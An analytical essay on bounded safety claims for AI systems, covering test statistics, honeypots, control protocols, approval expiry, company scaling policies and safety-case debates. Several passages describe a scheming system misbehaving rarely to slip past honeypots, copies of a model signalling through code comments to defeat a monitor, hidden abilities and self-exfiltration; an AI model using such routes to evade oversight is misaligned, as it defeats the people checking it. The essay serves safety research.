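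The ban on internet access does not appear in the formula, but it lets testers leave out everything the agent might read or do online. Vetting also helps with choosing tests, because the developer can ask 200 known firms how they plan to use the agent and build its tests from their code. The formula assumes representative tests, and if anyone could use the agent, nobody would know what a representative task was. Knowing which tasks are representative may help the developer more than the smaller number of tests.

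The assumption of independence is also easy to violate. An agent that handles a task well once will probably handle it well again, so running 300 tasks 100 times each does not give 30,000 independent tests.

An upper bound of one expected failure is not very reassuring either. If the true rate is at that bound, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure in the six months. A firm with good backups might accept that, but nobody would accept it for a catastrophe. To show that the chance of a catastrophe over 10,000 tasks is no more than 0.1%, the example Clymer and colleagues use, the developer would need about 30 million clean tests. Counting clean tests is therefore a practical way to support claims about fairly ordinary failures, but claims about catastrophes need an argument about what the system can do or what would stop it.

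### When someone is looking for the failure

The calculation also assumes that nobody is trying to make the agent fail. Suppose that one prompt in a million makes the agent wipe a disk. A developer who runs 30,000 random tests has a 97% chance of missing that prompt, and ordinary users will probably never type it either. But an employee with a grudge can search for it deliberately, and once he has found it, he can make the agent fail 100% of the time.

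Clymer and colleagues make the same point about jailbreaks, which users may collectively spend far more effort looking for than the testers did. Bounds still help, since 200 vetted firms contain fewer people with a motive to search than the whole internet, and a shorter window gives them less time. But the risk no longer falls in proportion to the number of tasks, because one successful search can be enough.

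The agent could also be choosing when to misbehave. Balesni and colleagues describe a scheming system that takes only one in 10,000 of its opportunities to misbehave. In their worked example, testers use 1,000 honeypots, which are staged situations that would tempt such a system. The system would get through all 1,000 without misbehaving about 90% of the time. If it then had an opportunity in each of 10,000 real tasks, it would have a 63% chance of taking at least one. With 30,000 honeypots, the testers would miss it only 5% of the time, assuming the system cannot tell a honeypot from a real opportunity.

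One response is to assume the worst and measure how often the best available attack succeeds. Balesni and colleagues illustrate this with hypothetical results for their internal agent. When testers tell the agent to carry out the wallet attack in a simulation, it succeeds about half the time. The company therefore cannot claim that the agent is unable to carry out the attack, even in this limited setting, and has to add safeguards.

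A red team then attacks each version of the safeguards. It defeats a monitor that uses a weaker model, because that monitor misses subtle attacks. It also defeats a monitor that uses a copy of the agent's own model, because the two copies can signal to each other through patterns in code comments. The third version adds classifiers that read the agent's internal activity. The monitoring now misses 1% of attacks, and human reviewers fail to recognise 0.5% of the attacks it flags. The share that gets past both is

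0.01 + 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.01495, or about 1.5%

Half of those attacks fail anyway because the agent makes mistakes, which leaves about 0.75%. In the example, a judge decides this is acceptable.

The 0.75% is the chance that an attack succeeds if the agent attempts one, so it is not comparable with a failure rate per task. The company does not have to know how likely an attack is, which makes the estimate cautious. But it must shut the agent down as soon as it catches an attack, or the agent could keep trying until one worked.

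If the agent can find better attacks than the red team that tested the safeguards, the true figure could be much higher than the estimate, and Balesni and colleagues know of no reliable way to show that the agent can't. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* argues that claims of this kind become difficult to justify once a system is about as capable as human experts. When Balesni and colleagues wrote, no one had validated the classifiers in the way the example requires.

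### A stated way to be wrong

Writing out the argument makes these weaknesses visible, which its supporters count as an advantage. In *Safety Cases*, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue that safety cases can help demonstrate safety to decision-makers. Buhl and colleagues are more specific, saying that a written argument exposes gaps in the reasoning and lets people who disagree find the step they disagree about. If a safeguard stops working, decision-makers can see which conclusions depended on it. They can also see whether and when the system is safe without being experts on it.

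None of this helps if the developer leaves out something important and the reviewer doesn't notice. Charles Haddon-Cave raised a similar concern about safety cases when he analysed the crash of an RAF Nimrod. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend that a separate group of experts write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, and that the regulator read both before deciding. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in other industries, although most practitioners think they do.

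A bounded claim gives a decision-maker grounds to revisit her decision after approving a system. If the developer of the coding agent had told its board only that the agent was safe, the board would have had no agreed way to tell whether that was false. With the bounded claim, the board can reopen the decision if an auditor finds that the 30,000 tests were mostly repeats, if the firms' real tasks look nothing like the tests, or if someone connects the agent to the internet. It can also count failures during the six months. If the firms report five cases of destroyed data, the claim is almost certainly wrong, because five or more would occur less than 1% of the time if the average were one.

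## The view that approval should lapse unless renewed

A bounded claim gives a board grounds to reopen a decision, but someone still has to notice those grounds. One answer is to treat a safety finding as a permission that expires unless renewed. Suppose the developer of the coding agent has permission for six months. If it does nothing, the 200 firms lose the agent in the seventh month. If the developer instead has a duty to review the claim after six months and does nothing, the firms keep using the agent. The two arrangements may require the same tests on the same dates and differ only in what happens when nobody acts.

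Whether approval lapses by default matters because the developer holds most of the evidence. A regulator who wants to withdraw an open-ended approval has to show that something has gone wrong, and she often doesn't have the logs and test results she needs to do that. If the approval lapses unless renewed, the developer has to bring her new evidence to keep selling, so it has a reason to pay for the tests.

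The main objection to expiry is the burden it creates, much of which falls on users. A hospital that has built its work around a model can't easily stop using it on a fixed day. The regulator knows this and may renew on weak evidence to avoid the disruption. Expiry would then add little except paperwork, so the case for it depends heavily on whether the regulator would refuse a renewal.

### Two precedents

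Nuclear regulators in many countries require periodic safety reviews, which the International Atomic Energy Agency recommends about every ten years. The operator compares the plant with current standards and takes account of ageing, past modifications and accidents elsewhere. A plant that hasn't changed can fail its review because of what engineers have learned since the last one. The same principle applies to AI models, though ten years is far too long an interval for them.

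The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, has a scheme based on changes to a device instead of dates. The maker of a device normally needs a new review before making a significant change. Since Congress authorised the scheme in late 2022, the maker can submit a "predetermined change control plan" that lists the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and how each affects the device's risks and benefits. If the agency approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without another review, but a significant change outside the plan generally needs a new submission.

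The device plan makes it easier to check up on the maker, because an inspector can look up whether a change is on the list instead of judging whether it is "significant". An AI developer would struggle to write such a list for a general-purpose model because, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out, developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand. They could list changes to tools and users more easily, since they decide on those themselves.

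### Dynamic safety cases

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes software that keeps a safety case connected to current measurements, so that people notice when the case is no longer true. Safety cases in other industries are mostly finished before deployment, and revising one by hand is slow and expensive. The proposal uses two methods from self-driving cars. Safety performance indicators are measurements with a threshold, each attached to a particular claim. Checkable safety arguments are written in a form that lets software test whether they still match the system they describe.

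They demonstrate the approach on the cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer claims its model can't turn a data analyst into a capable attacker, because the model solves 20% of the test puzzles and 40% would count as dangerous. The indicator is the model's score with the best scaffold available. Then somebody publishes a better scaffold, and the score rises to 45%.

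The software marks the claim about the data analyst as unsupported. It then follows the links upwards, marking the claim about conventional attacks, which depended on it, and then the top claim that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Claims about other attackers stay unchanged unless they rest on the same score. A reviewer can see within minutes which part of the argument has failed. Without the software, she might have to reread the whole document.

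Cârlan and colleagues call the process semi-automated because people must still decide whether to add safeguards and base the argument on them, restrict the model to fewer users, or withdraw it. They suggest connecting the system to the structures through which a company makes its safety decisions. But an alert alone doesn't stop the model from running, so for the approval to lapse, the claim would also have to name the person who must act, set a deadline, and settle whether the model stays in use while that person decides.

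The method depends on the quality of the original argument, which Cârlan and colleagues say is still what matters most, especially for the most severe risks. If the developer never thought of a kind of attack, no indicator tracks it, so every measurement can look fine even though the top claim is false. Some indicators also change too late, such as a count of confirmed attacks, which rises only after attacks have happened. That delay may be tolerable if an attack wipes disks, but it makes the count useless if an attack could start a pandemic.

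Another difficulty is that, as *A Structured Approach* notes, many organisations build applications on models that other companies maintain and may change without notice. A government department with a careful safety case for its own application may therefore not know that it needs to repeat its measurements.

### Early rules: compute and months

The first company policies set simple triggers for repeating tests. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms, so tripling both counts as a ninefold increase. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google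 DeepMind was "aiming to" test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

How often such a rule requires a test depends on how fast the field moves. If effective compute grows ninefold in a year, the number of months until it has grown *k* times is

12 × ln(*k*) / ln(9)

That gives just under four months for OpenAI's twofold rule, seven and a half for Anthropic's fourfold rule and nearly ten for Google DeepMind's sixfold rule. At that pace, the three-month rule would usually come first. If growth speeds up to 81-fold a year, the compute rules adapt to the faster progress because their intervals halve, while the three-month interval stays the same.

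The compute rule depended on a safety margin, because a developer that tests after every fourfold increase in compute needs to know that a model that passes today will still be below the danger level just before the next test. Anthropic's policy therefore asked for a sixfold margin. In a review of its first year, Anthropic (2026) conceded that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not give confident predictions of this kind. It relied instead on observation and rough predictions, and judged the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly.

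Anthropic also had trouble with the calendar rule. It finished one round of tests three days late, and in October 2024 it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. It said that the delay had improved the tests and that a longer interval would avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation", meaning hurried attempts to find out the most a model can do. This is reasonable evidence that a short interval can produce worse tests. It also shows the weakness of letting developers set their own intervals, since they can respond to a missed date by changing the rule.

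Compute also became a less reliable guide to capability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A rule triggered only by a doubling of compute can miss those improvements.

### The companies' current rules

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all its publicly deployed models, and internal models that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. The information may be up to 30 days old on publication, so just before the next report the public could be relying on information about seven months old.

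Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose relevant risks it has already publicly analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has analysed. The 30 days start when the company makes that determination, so a slow internal assessment delays the deadline.

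The rule for safeguards is looser. Anthropic commits to keeping its practices in line with its Risk Reports, or to tracking noteworthy deviations and reporting them, generally in the next report. It also says it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly raise the risk. A safeguard that the claim relied on could therefore change in month one without the public learning of it until month six. The chief executive and another senior officer must approve each report, but a late report does not suspend any model.

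OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties testing to deployments and sets no fixed interval after which an unchanged model needs fresh tests. The company measures the most closely watched capabilities at each "covered deployment". It uses automated tests, which can keep up with frequent releases, and checks those tests with periodic expert studies. Covered deployments include new frontier models. They also include significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or releasing its weights, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. OpenAI also promises to reassess safeguards "if new evidence emerges". This version of the framework may soon be replaced, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another.

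Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) requires a full capability assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. A later version of that model needs another only if it has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and if Google DeepMind believes that the increase could materially undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. The company can also skip the assessment for low-risk deployments, such as a release to a few trusted testers, if its internal governance body accepts the risk.

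Google DeepMind's framework sets no fixed interval for reassessing models, although the company promises "periodic" reassessments of those that might be able to evade basic oversight. It reviews the framework itself at least once a year. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the new version an improvement but objects that it still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The two conditions for a new assessment support this objection, because an outsider would need the company's test results to know whether a model version had met them.

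Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored how firmly twelve developers had committed to testing at a set frequency. Anthropic got 100% because it was the only developer to specify both a time interval and a change in compute. The Korean company Naver got 90% for promising tests every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Seven of the twelve scored 10% or less. Anthropic's score fits its older rules better than its current ones, which have no compute trigger.

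METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* gives a more favourable impression, listing nine of the same twelve companies as addressing how often to test. The findings are compatible because METR records whether a policy covers the subject, while Stelling and colleagues score how much it commits the company to. If both groups read similar versions of the policies, at least four of METR's nine companies mention testing frequency but commit to little. Stelling and colleagues warn that their scores measure written commitments and may not reflect what companies do.

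They also compared successive versions of Google DeepMind's framework. In version 2.0, the company said a safety case "will be updated" through red-teaming and revised threat models. In version 3.0, it said safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" by monitoring after release. The current version keeps the "may". Stelling and colleagues accept that internal practice may not have weakened along with the wording. But the old wording would have let an outsider accuse the company of breaking its promise if it never revised a safety case, and the new wording makes that very difficult.

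### The EU Code and California's SB 53

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is closer to renewal. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories carry out lighter tests at trigger points they define in advance, for example by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, computing power used in answering, or affordances. This list covers more triggers than most of the companies' own rules do, but each signatory chooses which ones to use.

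Signatories must also give the EU's AI Office a report on each model, with reasons for accepting its risks. They must update that report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that those reasons no longer hold. The Code gives examples: new training or tools have materially changed what the model can do, people use it in materially different ways, a serious incident has occurred, or new findings cast doubt on the original tests. A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish updating the report before releasing the change, which comes close to requiring renewed permission for the changed version.

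A signatory must send an update on its most capable models on the market at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed, a more capable model will replace it within a month, or it counts as similarly safe to a model already assessed. The first exception takes the opposite approach to the nuclear review, which is done partly to check whether an unchanged plant is still acceptable. An unchanged model needs a new report only if someone notices that the world around it has changed.

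California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. A developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report must state the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. The stated uses resemble the bounds of a safety claim, but this duty does not require a new report if customers start using an unmodified model for something else.

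SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. They must review their frameworks every year, and publish material changes with a justification within 30 days. According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is legally unclear what would count as one. This may encourage developers to write vague frameworks, since a promise to test "as appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to test every three months.

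| Rules | Interval | Trigger between intervals | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | 3–6 months | Release of a significantly more capable model, or a finding that an internal model is significantly riskier | Publish a Risk Report, or an analysis of that model |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | None fixed | A new covered deployment, or new evidence about safeguards | Measure capabilities, or reassess safeguards |
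| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | None fixed for models | A new frontier model, or a material capability increase that could undermine the case for accepting the risk | Carry out a full capability assessment |
| EU Code, July 2025 | 6 months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Grounds to believe that the reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold | Update the model report, before release if the change is deliberate |
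| SB 53, September 2025 | 3 months or another reasonable schedule, for internal use | A new or substantially modified model | Send the state a summary, or publish a report |

None of these rules ends a model's deployment because a date has passed. A developer that misses a deadline may face criticism or a fine, but its customers can keep using the model until somebody decides otherwise. Supporters of expiry can fairly say that nobody has tried their proposal yet. Companies and governments have adopted duties to reassess models, some firm and many at the developer's discretion.

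### What each kind of trigger misses

These rules have four kinds of triggers: a date, a change to the model, a change in its affordances, and an event outside the developer's control.

An expiry date is the easiest condition to check, and it ends an approval even if nobody has noticed a problem. But if a problem arises the day after a review, the date does nothing about it until the next one. Shorter intervals reduce that delay but, as Anthropic found, leave less time for careful tests. The right interval also depends on how fast models, scaffolds and attacks are improving, which the developer has to guess when it writes the claim.

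Triggers based on changes to the model focus reassessment where the risk is most likely to have changed. However, small updates can each stay below the threshold and still add up to a large change. Ten successive updates that each raise a model's score by 3% raise it by 34% in total. Google DeepMind's framework sensibly compares each new version with the last one that had a full assessment, so it counts these increases together. These triggers still miss changes outside the model, such as a better scaffold or a new jailbreak.

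A change in affordances can make an unchanged model more dangerous, so Sharkey and colleagues want auditors to examine such changes. OpenAI's rule on deployment conditions and the EU Code's reference to new tools both cover some of them. Google DeepMind's criterion for a new assessment concerns new versions and their capabilities, so connecting the same version to a company's email system would not clearly meet it. Google DeepMind does try to test models with the scaffolds people are likely to build, though. All such rules are also limited in practice, because a developer knows which tools it has provided but may not know which ones a customer has connected.

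Outside events include incidents, newly published jailbreaks and attackers learning to get more out of a model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) cites two developments that had added urgency to the company's work on safeguards, which were an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that a forthcoming model might reach OpenAI's highest level of cyber risk. A fixed review schedule would not have predicted the attack. But someone has to watch for such events, and ten of the twelve developers that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored 10% or less for monitoring outside changes in risk.

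An outside event can also lead a developer to relax its rules. OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind likewise considers what other public models can do when deciding whether the added risk from its own is acceptable. A bounded claim that allows for this should list a rival's release as a trigger and specify which way the standard may move. Otherwise, a reader may assume that reassessment can only make the rules stricter.

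The invented claim about twenty security firms has triggers of all four kinds, but the only outside event among them is the model acting outside its closed environment. If a stranger published a jailbreak in November 2026, no trigger would apply. The developer could keep the claim in force until it ends on 31 March 2027 without breaking its terms, even if every engineer at the firms had read about the jailbreak.

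## The view that bounds move the missing evidence elsewhere

The developer could add a trigger for published jailbreaks to the claim about the twenty security firms, but the claim would still depend on its limits on users and tools holding. Sceptics think the missing evidence has only moved to those limits, which the developer may have tested far less than the model.

### How much a breach adds

A scope breach is use or behaviour of the system outside the bounds that the claim assumed, such as an engineer lending his password to a friend. Three probabilities, each covering the whole validity window, are enough to state the sceptics' argument:

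- r_in is the chance of harm if the bounds hold.
- *b* is the chance of a scope breach.
- r_out is the chance of harm if there is a breach.

A breach either happens or it doesn't, so the total risk is

(1 − b) × r_in + b × r_out ≤ r_in + b × r_out

Suppose r_in is 0.001, as in the claim about the security firms, *b* is 0.05 and r_out is 0.1. The total is then at most 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.006, six times the figure the developer published. If nobody has tested what happens after a breach, a cautious reader has to take r_out as 1, which raises the limit to 0.051. All these numbers are invented, but we can use them to compare ways of reducing the risk.

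| Case | r_in | b | r_out | Total at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| Nobody has tested r_out | 0.001 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.051 |
| Risk inside the bounds falls tenfold | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.0051 |
| Breaches become half as likely | 0.001 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.0035 |
| Breaches become twice as likely and twice as dangerous | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.021 |

Making the model ten times safer inside its bounds lowers the total risk by 15%, while halving the chance of a breach lowers it by 42%. A developer that spends its whole testing budget inside the bounds may therefore be working on the smaller part of the risk.

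Each extra bound is also one more that people can breach. Suppose a claim limits the users, the tools and the purpose, and also assumes that nobody steals the weights. If each of these four conditions has a 1.25% chance of failing, *b* could be as high as 5%.

### Why breaches are worse than average

Estimating r_out from the harm the system would do if the developer lifted the limits for everyone would probably give too low a figure, because the people who break limits are not typical users.

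Suppose ten of a model's 1,000 users intend harm. Half of those ten break a limit on purpose, and one in a hundred of the other users, or about ten people, breaks one by accident. Hostile users are then 1% of all users but about a third of those who have broken a limit, so a user who has broken a limit is more than thirty times as likely to intend harm as a user chosen at random.

Both numbers also depend on the system's capabilities. A stronger model can do more damage after a breach, and it may also be more likely to escape or be stolen, as Sharkey and colleagues noted. If an upgrade doubles both *b* and r_out, the risk from breaches quadruples, and the total in the example rises from 0.006 to 0.021. A developer that measured *b* on last year's model and r_out on this year's would miss much of that increase.

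### What the tests themselves assume

The sceptics also doubt r_in. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute agree with Sharkey and colleagues that a test can't prove that a system lacks an ability. The paper's best example comes from tests of finding and exploiting software flaws, where GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one kind of flaw. With a new scaffold called Project Naptime and no retraining, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

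Barnett and Thiergart are less pessimistic about misuse than about systems that act on their own. To rule out misuse, testers only need to be better than attackers at getting dangerous work out of a model, not to find everything it could do. Testers might manage this if they can fine-tune the model and use versions without safety training, while attackers have only a monitored account. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle, but that the tests of 2024 were extremely likely to miss important threats or abilities. They expect testers to find it easier to outperform amateurs than agents of a hostile state, and they expect attackers to try harder to misuse a model that offers them something they can't do more cheaply without it.

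This part of Barnett and Thiergart's argument partly supports bounded claims. Limits on access give testers an advantage over attackers, so they improve the evidence as well as reducing the number of attackers. But the evidence then depends heavily on those limits. Someone who steals the weights is outside the claim's bounds and can fine-tune the model as freely as the testers did, for much longer, so the developer can no longer use the test results to judge how much the thief can do. They therefore say that security matters especially when a model is safe only with limited affordances.

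Testers have to find nearly everything that a system acting on its own can do, because it may use abilities that no human knew how to draw out. It may also hide its abilities. Fine-tuning can uncover a hidden skill if people can supply examples of success, which they can't do for an attack that no human has thought of.

### Ten assumptions

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists ten assumptions behind safety arguments that rest on tests. Three concern existing models: that testers have considered every way the system could cause harm, that a system which fails the test tasks would also fail at the real ones, and that testers got the model to perform as well as it can. Barnett and Thiergart think a developer might be able to justify all three for misuse, with a lot of expert help. For systems acting on their own, they find the first much harder to justify and don't know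 how anyone could justify the other two.

The other seven concern future models. Developers try to catch danger early by testing for "precursor" abilities, simpler skills that should appear before the dangerous ones. For example, a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door.

| Assumption about future models | Barnett and Thiergart's verdict |
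|---|---|
| Testers have considered every way the next models could cause harm | Perhaps justifiable for misuse, but not yet; not feasible for systems acting on their own |
| The test tasks are a good measure of the precursors | Much the same difficulties as with existing models |
| A model must have the precursors before it can be dangerous | Nobody can rigorously justify this at present |
| Testers get the most out of the model on the precursors | Much the same difficulties as with existing models |
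| Precursors appear early enough for testers to catch them before the danger arrives | Nobody can robustly justify this |
| Testers track everything that makes models more capable | May be feasible, if developers report honestly |
| Forecasts based on the tests are accurate | No track record yet, and perhaps too few generations of models to build one |

Rules that allow training to continue between tests probably depend most on the assumption about early warning. Precursors and dangerous abilities might appear together if the same improvement produces both. Anthropic later admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish its safety margin, which suggests that the worry was practical.

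A narrow scope helps because a claim about one unchanged model for six months avoids most of these seven assumptions. The developer needs them again if it wants to replace the model with a newer version during that period, or to continue training a successor because the current model passed. Even a claim about an unchanged model must allow for better scaffolds, as the jump from 5% to 71% shows.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions and justify them, except where publication would itself be dangerous, and to have outside experts review the justifications. They want development and some deployments to stop if tests show that a system is too likely to be dangerous, or if the developer can't adequately justify its assumptions. For high-risk systems, the reviewers would have to judge that the assumptions hold "with very high probability". Developers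 who can't meet this standard should still run tests, but shouldn't present the results as an argument for safety.

Much of this resembles what supporters of safety cases already propose. For example, the template by Goemans and colleagues has a place for assumptions beside each step. Barnett and Thiergart go further by attaching a consequence to assumptions that can't be justified. They think nobody can currently justify several of them, so a regulator who applied their rule strictly would have to halt much of frontier development. People will see that halt as a reason to reject the rule or as its purpose, depending on how likely they consider catastrophe.

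In their paper on what evaluations can and cannot do, Barnett and Thiergart admit that they have no adequate replacement for tests as the main way of ensuring safety. Their interim suggestions include giving outside auditors the same model access as developers and setting the limits for halting development well below the level at which a model would be dangerous. They also want layered security against outsiders, disloyal staff and models that try to copy themselves to outside computers.

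### The Nimrod and "paper safety"

Safety engineers debated written safety arguments, known as safety cases, long before anyone applied them to AI. On 2 September 2006, an RAF reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had reached a very hot pipe, a danger that the aircraft's safety case had missed.

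Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. According to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the safety case took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and was "a lamentable job from start to finish". Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, described how this happened. The aircraft's original manufacturers wrote the safety case without involving the crews and engineers who flew and maintained it, very few of whom knew the document existed. The writers left 40% of the risks open or without proper controls, including the one that killed the crew, and the customer signed it off during a slide presentation. Haddon-Cave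 called the result "paper safety", meaning paperwork that reassures people without making anything safer. He found that military safety cases tended to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. Auditors mostly checked whether the writers had followed the procedure, not whether they were right.

XV230 caught fire on a routine mission, so the fatal hazard was inside the bounds. The case is mainly evidence that an organisation can get r_in badly wrong even with a long document about it. But the aircraft's circumstances had also changed. The RAF had used its Nimrods more heavily since the late 1990s and kept postponing their retirement, while safety cases for old aircraft tended to describe their original design and ignore their age. An AI developer would make a similar mistake if it kept relying on its original tests to renew a claim.

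Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the problem is the safety case method itself. She studied safety cases after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when many people proposed them for American offshore drilling, and wrote a paper against them. She summarised her reasons in *NYTimes* (Leveson 2014), a mailing-list discussion named after a newspaper article. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, affects both the people who write a safety case and the people who review it. Regulators can't be expert in every kind of argument that a company might choose. A European regulator told her that the systems in his industry had become too complex for regulators to understand in detail, so he accepted the companies' probability estimates. When she asked how he could know whether the estimates were reasonable, he had no answer. A regulator who reads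 that *b* is 0.05 would also need a way to know whether that estimate is reasonable.

She also doubted that governments would pay for proper reviews. Norway had about 100 highly trained staff doing compliance and audit work on 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. Few people had objectively compared safety cases with other kinds of regulation, and civil aviation, which relies on prescriptive rules, has one of the best accident records.

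Other engineers accept part of this. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider the risk of confirmation bias a credible objection. They reject some other criticisms because these rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of the bias.

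It is less clear that Leveson's alternative would avoid the bias. Leveson argued that the bias can't arise when a company follows a required process, because the company doesn't choose which evidence to show the regulator. Peter Ladkin (2014), another engineer in the discussion, asked why the people who certify civil aircraft don't suffer from it just as badly. Her remedy is also harder to apply to AI than her criticism, because prescriptive rules depend on a history of accidents and proven designs, which frontier developers mostly lack.

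Haddon-Cave, the judge whose inquiry supplies the best-known argument against trusting the paperwork, still called safety cases "invaluable" if people use them properly. In the passages of his inquiry reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he concludes that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230. He also agreed with two York engineers, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, that no system is absolutely safe and that operators normally receive systems with limitations. A safety case should therefore argue that the risks are under control, not that the system is safe. The reasoning behind bounded claims is similar.

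### Arguing for safety or reporting the risk

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research applies the worry about bias to AI companies. He argues that asking researchers to write a safety case puts them in the mindset of arguing that the model is safe, which is bad for their judgement. He thinks the effect is worse because the company very likely wouldn't stop if they failed to make a good case, and would press them to make it look as good as possible. For example, a researcher who has to explain why a coding model will stay offline will naturally list the firewalls, while one who has to report the risk has more reason to look for a connection that somebody forgot to close.

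Greenblatt would have companies publish risk reports instead. These would collect the evidence on both sides, including incidents, broken commitments, interviews with staff and risks the company can't rule out. Outside experts with no financial stake would review each report and anything the company had removed from it.

Greenblatt also considers the objection to his proposal that evidence will be thin and companies can avoid looking for more. "The company can't show that this is safe" would then sound like a reason to pause, while "nobody has shown that this is dangerous" would sound like permission to go ahead. He agrees that the burden of proof should be on developers, but he expects an emphasis on safety cases to produce bad ones, and doubts that "that safety case was poorly done" would move anyone to strong action. He would still let a company put a safety case in its risk report, where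 others could criticise it.

Changing the format won't necessarily fix the omissions. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, and the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* criticizes the first, which is 104 pages long, for leaving out some kinds of risk without a section explaining why.

Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan reply to Greenblatt in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They say his complaint applies to safety cases done badly, as a rubber stamp. A proper safety case collects evidence about risks from the start of development until the system's retirement, which is much of what he asks for. They also think he echoes their own criticism of AI safety cases, which tend to justify a finished model by saying that testers found nothing wrong. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, not just because they passed their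 test flights.

This is a fair defence of the method, but as a prediction about companies it doesn't answer Greenblatt's main point. He expects bad safety cases because of companies' incentives, which a better textbook doesn't change. The Nimrod's safety case was also bad, even though it was produced in a country with decades of experience in writing them. There is a little evidence on the other side. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic says that working on a real deployment, after exercises about hypothetical models, changed his team's focus dramatically and usefully. That is one team's opinion of its own work, but it suggests that writing the argument can lead people to look at the actual security systems.

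Feakins, Habli and Morgan are sceptical of the risk cases that Clymer and colleagues want a separate team to write. Haddon-Cave recommended replacing safety cases with risk cases, not using both, and Britain's Ministry of Defence has since rejected risk cases. An opposing team might still work, but AI companies that set one up would not be adopting a proven practice.

### When moving the gap is progress

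Supporters of bounded claims can accept most of this and still argue that moving the missing evidence to the boundary is an improvement if the boundary is easier to test than the model's whole behaviour. Nobody can try every prompt on a model, but an engineer can check whether a computer has a network connection, and a company can hire people to try to break into its servers.

In the inequality, a developer that knows nothing about what happens after a breach can set r_out to 1 and concentrate on *b*. If r_in is 0.001, showing that *b* is at most 0.001 keeps the total risk to at most 0.002. By the arithmetic for clean tests, showing this through waiting alone would take about 3,000 six-month windows without a breach, or 1,500 years, so the evidence has to come from inspecting the boundary and attacking it. That may work well for a sealed machine but badly for a list of vetted users, because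 inspection can't reveal what an engineer plans to do with an answer.

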